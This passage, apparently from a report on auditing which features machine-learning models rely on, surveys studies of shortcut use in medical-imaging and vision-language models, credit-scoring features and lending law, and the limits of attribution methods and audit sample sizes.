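A small drop in accuracy without the image isn't necessarily a fault, because the questions also describe the patient, and a good doctor might often make the diagnosis from that description. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still answered 37.7% of them correctly without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is the better response for a patient.

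The answer options seem to have provided some of the clues. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%. The model may have seen the original questions during training, or learned which diagnoses tend to be correct in such lists.

Gu and colleagues also replaced 40 images with ones that matched a previously wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this as reliance on memorized pairs of images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. GPT-5 still followed the new image about half the time.

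Removing the image can give the wrong impression of how much a model uses it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight research systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64% of its correct answers without the image, but it mostly answered "no" in that condition, and many of those answers happened to be right. An auditor who saw only the 64% might wrongly conclude that the model hardly used the X-rays.

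Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also swapped each X-ray for another patient's. The right answer stayed the same if both patients had the finding or both lacked it, and changed if only one had it. The table shows how often each kind of swap changed an answer that had been correct. A perfect reader would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last.

| Model | Accuracy, original images | Changed when the right answer stayed the same | Changed when the right answer changed |
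|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 26% | 48% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 24% | 54% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (never sees the image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 14% | 15% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, so the X-ray had no influence on its answers. The X-ray did influence Mistral-Small-4-119B's answers, but they changed about as often when the finding was the same as when it was different, so the model was responding to something other than the finding. Removing the image would not have distinguished this from a useful response. Even the three models that used the image properly failed to change about half of their correct answers when they should have.

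A model that sees only the question can still do well if the test set is unbalanced. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8%, more than any multimodal model that used the image. Always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. On another part of the test, where each finding was present in half the patients, the model scored 46.4%. The name of a finding was a valid feature in the first set of questions but useless in the second, much like the hospital in the pneumonia study.

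On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the eight models tested scored between 50% and 73%. These results don't establish how newer models or products in clinical use would perform.

### When a shortcut carries clinical information

Some features that look like shortcuts are real evidence about the patient. Melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin, and breast cancer is more common in women. The use of a portable scanner can indicate that a patient is too ill to be moved. A model that ignored such facts could make worse predictions, so an auditor needs to establish how much influence they should have.

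The disease rates provide a simple predictive reference. Suppose a disease has a rate of $p_1$ among patients from one place and $p_2$ among those from another, and that it looks the same in both. For two patients whose X-rays are otherwise equally suspicious, knowing the place should change the log-odds of disease by

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Among patients with portable X-rays at Mount Sinai, the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The formula gives a log-odds difference of 0.36, which means the odds of pneumonia were 1.4 times as high on the wards. If changing only the traces of the department in an image changed a model's log-odds by 2, most of that influence would be excess. Between Mount Sinai and NIH, the formula gives 3.76, or 43 times the odds. Some of that difference comes from Mount Sinai's looser labels, so 3.76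 would be too much weight to give the hospital when predicting the disease itself.

An auditor should calculate this separately for each hospital that plans to use the model, because the rates differ. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that a model's reliance on a demographic attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect on the disease. An attribute can help diagnose a disease without causing it, but a causal relationship may be more likely to hold at another hospital than one that depends on local routines.

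A feature can also be predictive at every hospital and still be useless for diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so in most hospitals an X-ray with a tube is more likely to show a collapsed lung. A model that relies on tubes could therefore pass tests at many outside hospitals. Zech and colleagues point out that it might then miss the condition in emergency patients, who haven't been treated yet. Patients who still need a diagnosis don't have tubes, so the feature has no predictive validity among them, even though it does among all patients. An auditor could detect the problem by measuring the model's accuracy only on X-rays taken before treatment.

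Evidence can also be counted twice when the doctor already knows the feature. A doctor who orders a portable X-ray knows that the patient is very ill. If the model raises its score because the scanner is portable, and the doctor then raises the estimate again because the patient is so ill, the final diagnosis gives the patient's condition too much weight. This could happen even if the scanner's influence on the model exactly matched the predictive reference. An auditor could look for this by comparing doctors' diagnoses with and without the model, separately for portable and fixed scanners.

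## What has been found in credit?

Credit models are easier to audit than medical imaging models. Most of them use a table with columns such as income, debts and payment history, whereas an X-ray has no list of features, so researchers often have to guess what a network is using. Lenders also learn later whether each borrower repaid. US lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing them, so they need to know which features lowered a score.

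The main gap in the evidence is that lenders see repayment only for the loans they approve, another case of selective labels.

### Phones, email addresses and unpaid bills

Features that seem irrelevant to credit can predict repayment. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that ships goods before customers pay. They counted a purchase as a default if the customer ignored three reminders and the shop sent the claim to a debt collector. The shop had a credit bureau score for 254,808 of these purchases, and 0.94% of those ended in default. It also recorded details that customers reveal just by visiting or registering on its website.

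| Customers | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Ordered on a desktop computer | 0.74% |
| Ordered on a mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Used Apple's iOS | 1.07% |
| Used Android | 1.79% |
| Had an email address from T-Online, a premium internet provider | 0.51% |
| Had an email address from Yahoo | 1.96% |
| Ordered between midnight and 6 a.m. | 1.97% |
| Mistyped their email address | 5.09% |
| Highest fifth of credit scores | 0.39% |
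| Lowest fifth of credit scores | 2.12% |

These are marginal associations. To estimate incremental validity, Berg and colleagues compared models with and without the digital details. The AUC was 0.683 with the credit score alone, 0.696 with the digital details alone and 0.736 with both. Adding the details to the score raised the AUC by 0.053, and adding the score to the details raised it by 0.040. Predictions from the digital details had a correlation of only about 0.10 with the credit score, so the two sources overlap little. Results were similar for customers whose data the researchers had not used to fit the models. The details also predicted default about as well for customers who had no credit score.

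With the other digital details held fixed, customers who mistyped their email address had about 5.25 times the odds of default of those who didn't, so an auditor would have been wrong to assume that typing errors were unrelated to credit here. That figure could serve as the shop's predictive reference. Compared with it, a model that ignored typing errors would have a shortfall, and one that multiplied the odds by 20 would have an excess.

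The reference might not suit another lender. Berg and colleagues suggest that a customer's device is a proxy for income, because iPhone owners tend to be richer. If so, the device would improve predictions less at a bank that already verifies income. The German credit score may draw on gender, age and past addresses, which US credit bureaus are not allowed to use, so the digital details might improve on an American score by a different amount.

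The shop had also used both the credit score and the digital details to reject customers with a predicted default rate above 10%. The results therefore cover only the customers it accepted. The shop may have rejected few people, though, because the cutoff is far above the average default rate.

If lenders openly used such features, customers could change them. Berg and colleagues found that people who typed their name and address entirely in lower case defaulted more than twice as often as those who used capitals, but switching to capitals costs nothing. Buying a newer phone is expensive, so the device might remain predictive for longer. In the journal version of the study, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) report that a digital footprint affects access to credit and reduces default rates.

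### Credit scores that are noisier for some applicants

A standard credit score can have lower predictive validity for some groups than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million US consumers to data on mortgages, property and demographics. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default after people applied for a mortgage. Its AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others, and its $R^2$ was 16% to 18% lower.

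Blattner and Nelson dealt with selective labels in two ways. First, they checked whether rejected mortgage applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, default on other loans was highly correlated with default on the mortgage, which supports using one as a proxy for the other. Second, they used the fact that banks lend more freely just before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to serve their local communities. The extra loans helped them estimate the default risk of people who only just qualify. With this second method, they estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

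A noisier score deserves less weight. Suppose that creditworthiness has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in two groups, and that the credit score equals creditworthiness plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The best linear weight on the score is then

$$w = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 1.1 in the other, the best weights are 0.80 and 0.45. A single weight of 0.70 would be too low for the first group and too high for the second. A lender that used it would be too pessimistic about low-scoring members of the second group and too optimistic about high-scoring ones.

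Lenders generally can't weight the score differently by race, because race is a prohibited input in credit scoring. But some of the score's noise comes from *thin files*, which contain few loans or a short history. Lenders can see how thin a file is, so a model could give the score less weight for thin files without knowing the applicant's race.

Better weights would not make the predictions equally accurate. In the example, the best estimates correlate 0.89 with creditworthiness in the first group but only 0.67 in the second. Blattner and Nelson likewise found in real data that training a separate model for each group, or giving some groups more influence during training, hardly changed the gap in accuracy. Differences in the contents of credit files explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no past defaults, and adding data on payday loans didn't explain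 it.

They also simulated the mortgage market with equally precise scores for all groups. Disparities in approval rates fell by up to half. Nearly half of the increase in approvals for minority applicants came from fewer rejections of people who made economic sense to lend to. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, including normally distributed noise.

### A student lender and the default rates of colleges

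A legal case against a lender can show that it used a feature without showing whether the feature predicted default. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the *cohort default rate*, a US Department of Education figure for the average rate of loan default at each college. An applicant's score therefore depended partly on how other borrowers from the same college had repaid.

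The office alleged in the settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, that this feature led to disparities in approval rates and loan terms, and that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to be penalized than White applicants. Earnest settled while denying the allegations, so no court ruled on whether they were true.

The settlement document gives no figure for how well the cohort default rate predicted repayment among Earnest's applicants, or for how much it changed their scores. It alleges that people chose the model's features and weights by hand, and that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether the features were predictive. If so, the weight on the cohort default rate could easily have been too low or too high.

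The rate could have had some predictive validity, for example because graduates of some colleges earn less. Its incremental validity is harder to guess. A refinancing lender can look at an applicant's own income and payment history, which might make the college's rate redundant. The rate may also include many people who left without a degree, while people who refinance may mostly be graduates with jobs.

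Earnest could have investigated this by fitting a model to its repayment records with and without the feature. The settlement requires Earnest to keep data suitable for such a test, including each application's inputs, the model's prediction, the decision, and the payment history of any resulting loan. It also bans the cohort default rate and school rank from Earnest's models, regardless of the test's result.

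The office also alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate earlier refinancing decisions. A model trained this way can reproduce any excess influence a feature had on those decisions, just as a hiring model can when it is trained on recruiters' choices.

### Language models as credit classifiers

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, compared three small, off-the-shelf language models with LightGBM, a conventional program that combines many decision trees. They used about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, the lending site whose data Chen, Janizek and colleagues also used in their experiment with Shapley values. They fitted LightGBM to 80% of the loans. The language models had to estimate each loan's probability of repayment from 21 of its features, without seeing examples of past loans.

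The table shows each model's AUC and the average size of its Shapley attributions for some features, calculated from 250 loans. Grade is LendingClub's risk rating, from A to G, and sub-grade is a finer version of it.

| | LightGBM | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
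| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Share of available credit in use | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| Length of the loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

LightGBM learned from actual repayments, so it can serve as a rough predictive reference. By that standard, all three language models gave too little weight to the length of the loan, and Gemma gave too much to the share of available credit in use. Grade and sub-grade overlap almost completely, so an auditor should treat them as one feature, and the different split of weight between them isn't necessarily a mistake.

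The direction of a feature's effect also differed between models. A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's estimate of repayment but lowered all three language models' estimates. Lenders charge riskier borrowers more, but the sub-grade already reflects most of the risk information in the interest rate, and the association that remains could go either way. The language models may therefore have counted the same evidence twice, once in the sub-grade and again in the interest rate.

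AlMarri and colleagues separately asked the language models whether each feature would help, hurt or not affect an application. They compared the answers with the Shapley attributions for two features, sub-grade and the ratio of debt to income. The answers mostly agreed with the attributions, except that Gemma's answer was that a high debt ratio makes repayment less likely, while high ratios raised its estimates of repayment. The question covered only the direction of each feature's effect, so the answers can't show whether the models can accurately report how much weight they give each feature.

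Every loan in this dataset had already passed LendingClub's screening. Berg and colleagues calculated an AUC of only 0.598 for US credit scores among LendingClub loans, compared with 0.683 for the German score at the furniture shop. Range restriction may partly explain the difference. A reference fitted to LendingClub's approved loans could therefore understate how much weight some features should have when a lender decides whom to approve.

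### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, and Regulation B sets out the details. The lender must identify the factors that influenced the decision against the applicant, whether or not they predict repayment.

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest's notices sometimes gave the wrong reasons. Employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that at times lacked some educational features, even though features such as the cohort default rate affected scores. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. In those cases, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had declined the application without being able to see how it had reached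 its decision.

As with Shapley attributions, even an accurate calculation of the main reason for a refusal depends on the comparison group. The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders compare a refused applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose a refused applicant gets 2 points for income and 3 for credit history. If all applicants average 4 points on each, the main reason is income, where the applicant is 2 points below average. If those who only just passed average 4 for income and 6 for credit history, the main reason becomes credit history, where the applicant is 3 points below their average.

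Overlapping features cause another problem. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a research model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. A past default was one of the strongest features in a simple logistic regression, but ranked 16th of 17 by Shapley attribution in their more complex model. They explain that the loan grade reflects past defaults, so the complex model relied on the grade. A notice that cited only the grade would describe the model accurately, but the applicant might not learn that an old default had affected the grade.

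Some lenders may want a language model to turn attributions into readable reasons. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three off-the-shelf models on this task in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*. When the prompt supplied a ranking of features, the models copied it almost perfectly, with one misnamed feature in 3,000 outputs.

The models did much worse when they had to work out the ranking themselves. Geng and colleagues gave them an applicant's data and the predicted risk from a separate credit model, then asked for the four most important of 24 features. The table shows the share of the models' picks that matched the credit model's top four, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

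| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | Tree-based model, no examples | Tree-based model, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Choosing four features at random would match 17% on average, so without examples the language models did little better than chance and sometimes worse. Their poor match with the logistic regression may be partly due to how Geng and colleagues ranked its features, which was by multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's value. Unless they first subtracted the feature's average from that value, a feature with a high value for everyone could top every list without explaining why one applicant was riskier than another.

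Giving a language model the attributions doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. Pratama and Tseng gave a small one, phi-2, the four main attributions for an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. Their credit model had estimated a 94% chance of default, mainly because of the size of the loan. Phi-2's explanation omitted the loan size and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered the estimate.

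This was a single case, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur, and phi-2 is much smaller than the leading models. Geng and colleagues got better results, but they tested only whether models preserved the order of the features, not whether the models described the direction of each effect correctly. Pratama and Tseng recommend automatically checking that each explanation names only features from the prompt, gives the right direction for each and includes the most important one. If an explanation fails, they recommend that the lender use a fixed template instead.

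### Disparate impact and less discriminatory alternatives

For decades, Regulation B also recognized an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. A lending practice could break the law without intent to discriminate if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender couldn't justify it. As in employment law, even a justified practice could be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would work equally well.

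As in hiring, auditing individual features can help find such an alternative, but the choice is harder when the feature has some predictive validity. Suppose repayment depends on $x + 0.2w + e$, where $x$ is an applicant's own finances, $w$ is the repayment record of the applicant's college and $e$ is everything the lender can't know. All three are independent with variance 1. Two groups have the same average finances, but one averages half a standard deviation lower on $w$. The lender sets a cutoff that approves half of the group with the higher average $w$.

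| Model's weight on $w$ | Correlation with repayment within each group | Lower group's approval rate relative to the other's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 (the best weight) | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.2 makes the model more accurate and removes most of the disparity. Dropping the feature removes the rest of the disparity but lowers the correlation by about 0.01. These measurements are relevant to the legal question of whether the less accurate model would serve the lender as well, but they are not enough to answer it.

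In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, removed the effects test. The regulation now states that the test does not apply under the Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the agency had never taken this position in the law's nearly 50 years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, but had limited immediate effect on federal enforcement. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

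Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations filed the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) in Washington in May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will run until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

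Lenders still have reasons to test for disparate impact. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. It also advises them to keep checking for proxy discrimination. The Massachusetts claim about Earnest's use of college default rates rested on both the federal credit law and state consumer protection law. While the new rule stands, a similar claim would have to rely more on state law. The rule's main changes do not concern the duty to give reasons for a refusal.

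The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. In 2025 the court ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles used to turn their data into the result. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Once its rules for such systems apply, developers will have to document their systems' accuracy and examine their data for bias.

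## How reliable are these audits?

An audit can miss a gap that exists or report one that doesn't. Researchers can't count these errors on an ordinary model because they don't know for certain which features it uses. They therefore train models with a known flaw and check whether each audit method finds it. They also run the methods on models without the flaw to look for false alarms.

### Tests with planted flaws

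Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data of image classifiers for *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added a hospital's tag to the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so a network could recognize that group from the tag. For other networks, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background. They called a network flawed if adding the shortcut to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to the matching group, and sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

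They then used four attribution methods to make *heat maps*, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. For a flawed network, the ideal map of a tagged image would highlight only the tag. The table shows how closely the actual maps resembled that ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical. Each range covers all four methods.

| Task | Flawed networks | Sound networks |
|---|---|---|
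| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag in flawed networks, but also in sound ones that hardly responded to it. With dog breeds, an auditor could barely have told the flawed networks from the sound ones. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it, where a heat map can't highlight it. The maps of untagged images did differ between flawed and sound networks, but an auditor usually has no sound copy for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal shortcuts nobody suspected.

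Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some saw heat maps, some saw a concept test, which measures how much predictions depend on a concept the user defines in advance, and others saw a ranking of the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

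| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warned about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the flawed model, but no group clearly rejected it. The ranking of training images lowered the sound model's rating as much as the flawed model's. Only people who had both a warning and the concept test rejected the flawed model.

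A newer experiment suggests why heat maps raise false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the training data, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. The watermark's presence in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the five attribution methods highlighted the watermark area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

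Some of this highlighting was correct. The AUC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark, so the watermark had some influence even on these networks. But the maps barely distinguished this small influence from a large one. A simple change to the test data distinguished them much better. The AUC of the networks trained on the informative watermark fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer matched the label.

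*Hide and Seek* (2026) tested its attribution method by adding a cue to increasing shares of the training images. As a network comes to depend on the cue, its accuracy on clean images should fall, and so should the attributions to the real content. The paper's method followed this pattern on two image collections, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82, but three versions of a rival method did not follow it consistently. The method's developers chose the test themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

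### Finding suspects and checking them

Counterfactual tests can confirm a planted flaw, and Adebayo and colleagues used one to decide which networks were flawed. But the auditor has to know what to change. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for suspects in text classifiers:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that detects the pattern.
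2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label, and repeats the check on separate texts.
3. Another test keeps those where the classifier tends to predict the associated label even when that label is wrong.
4. A language model edits each pattern out while preserving the meaning, and the auditor records whether the prediction changes.

The last step matters because a classifier may not use an association that exists in its training data. In one collection of sentence pairs, the two sentences were more likely to contradict each other when the word "never" appeared (odds ratio 2.86), but that alone doesn't show that a classifier relies on "never". The method confirmed that BERT used nine of ten patterns and that RoBERTa, a similar model, used six.

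On movie-review sentiment, the audit found no patterns that the classifiers used. Nobody had planted a flaw there, so this could be a correct negative result or a miss. Retraining to remove the suspected patterns didn't help, which makes a miss less likely.

Such searches are harder when cases that break the shortcut's pattern are rare. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested a tool that groups heat maps to reveal a model's different strategies. The tool struggled with complex features and with data that had few such cases. If a hospital marker matches the diagnosis in 99% of 500 validation images, only five images show how the model performs when the two disagree. A model that gets three of those five right could have a true accuracy on such images of about 15% to 95%.

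An auditor can also measure influence correctly and still report a false gap. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes *suppressors*, features that are unrelated to the outcome but help a model remove noise from another feature. Suppose ability and exam easiness are independent, each with variance 1, and an exam score is their sum. A model given the score and the easiness can recover ability exactly by subtracting one from the other. Easiness is uncorrelated with ability, so an auditor who looked only at that correlation would call all of its influence excess. Yet leaving easiness out raises the lowest achievable squared error from 0 to 0.5. Measuring incremental validity avoids this mistake because it takes that increase in error into account.

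### When methods disagree

Many auditors run several attribution methods and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on models of criminal risk, credit, news topics and photographs.

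How much the methods disagreed depended on the data. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, two methods that score whole regions had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two that score single pixels had one of 0.001. Disagreement was generally at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

Two methods can disagree and both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a score is $2x + z$, both features average zero, and an applicant has $x = 1$ and $z = 3$. A method that measures slopes ranks $x$ first, because a small change in $x$ has twice the effect of the same change in $z$. A method that divides up the applicant's score ranks $z$ first, because $z$ contributed 3 points and $x$ only 2. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since all five methods in Clark and colleagues' experiment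 highlighted the watermark.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would trust when the two differed. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or didn't know how to decide. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the question first and then a method that answers it.

### What an attribution can prove

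In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked whether an attribution can show how a model's output would change if one feature of a particular case changed slightly. Their theorem covers SHAP and other methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output.

An auditor can't always tell from a feature's attribution whether a small change in that feature would change the score. In one simple credit model, the score rises steadily with income. An applicant with average income gets an attribution of zero for income, although any change in income would change the score. Another model gives 1 point to everyone who earns above $50,000, which is half of the applicants, and 0 to the rest. Someone who earns $80,000 gets an attribution of 0.5, although a small raise or pay cut would not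 change the score.

The theorem makes this general. Suppose an auditor uses only the attribution to decide whether a model is sensitive to a feature near one case. *Sensitivity* is the chance of detecting a response that exists, and *specificity* is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. In the worst case over a sufficiently flexible class of models,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

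Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1. The proof constructs models that behave differently near the case but have the same attribution because their outputs elsewhere offset the difference.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP was close to guessing in almost all tests. Simpler methods that measure slopes near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and it concerns small changes to individual cases. It doesn't rule out using attributions to describe how much a feature contributes to scores across a population.

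Running the model repeatedly does work. If the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ random queries within a distance $\delta$ can detect a change of size $\varepsilon$ with no false alarms and with

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Five queries give a sensitivity of 92% when $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. A similar guarantee for ten pixels of a watermark takes roughly 20,000 queries.

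### Equally accurate models that use different features

Suppose an application form records the same skill twice, as $x_1$ and $x_2$. One model uses only $x_1$, another uses only $x_2$, and a third averages them. All three give every real applicant the same score, yet changing $x_1$ alone has a full effect on the first model, none on the second and half on the third. If a vendor retrains its model, the influence of $x_1$ can therefore change completely while the model's accuracy and the predictive validity of $x_1$ stay the same. The combined influence of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is the same in all three models, so it is safer to report.

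Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a related limit on rankings of features. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger attribution.
- It is *stable* if it stays the same when developers retrain the model.
- It is *complete* if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties.

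No ranking of features can be complete, stable and faithful if some retrained models rely more on income and others more on the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one above the other. If a stable ranking puts income first, it must do so for every model, which is unfaithful to the models that rely more on the ratio. Putting the ratio first is unfaithful to the models that rely more on income. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

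One simulation used 10,000 loan applications that included five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Its 25 models differed only in their random choices during training. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. The most common change was between salary and bonus, so a notice that gave the reason as "income" would avoid some of these changes.

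The order of two correlated features becomes nearly random when they are also about equally important, but correlation alone doesn't cause this instability. In real LendingClub data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order held because age mattered about three times as much. In another simulation, income and the debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99 and changed places only 8% of the time. Across 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order changed in more than 10% of the retrained models.

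Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties. In the loan simulation, this gave every refused applicant a stable main reason. But the average describes what a training procedure tends to produce, and a refused applicant is entitled to the reasons for the lender's own model's decision. If that model relied on salary, reporting a tie between salary and bonus would not be quite accurate, even if the tie were stable.

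Retraining a model can change the order of its features much more than random error in the attributions does. When Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs changed order more than 10% of the time. When they kept one network and recalculated its attributions with different random background cases, 11% of pairs changed order that often, and 4% did with larger samples. An auditor who gets the same result twice from one model therefore has little evidence that it will hold after retraining.

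### How many cases an audit needs

For a counterfactual test, an auditor can calculate the chance of missing an effect in advance. Suppose a model selects 50% of applicants, and the auditor wants to detect a feature that raises this to 55%. With unrelated applicants in each arm of the test, the number needed per arm is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

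Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection, or *power*. With $p_1 = 0.50$ and $p_2 = 0.55$, the audit needs about 1,560 applicants per arm. Detecting a 1-point change would take about 25 times as many.

Matched pairs need fewer. If $q$ is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different decisions and $d$ is the average change, the number of pairs is about

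$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(q - d^2)}{d^2}$$

If the feature changes 10% of decisions in one direction and 5% in the other, $q$ is 0.15, $d$ is 0.05, and about 460 pairs are enough. If the model is so erratic that its two answers differ in half of the pairs, matching does not reduce the sample size needed.

Small audits also exaggerate the effects they find. With 200 unrelated applicants in each arm, the auditor would detect the 5-point effect only about 17% of the time. An estimate would have to reach almost 10 points to be statistically significant, so any reported effect would be at least about twice the true one.

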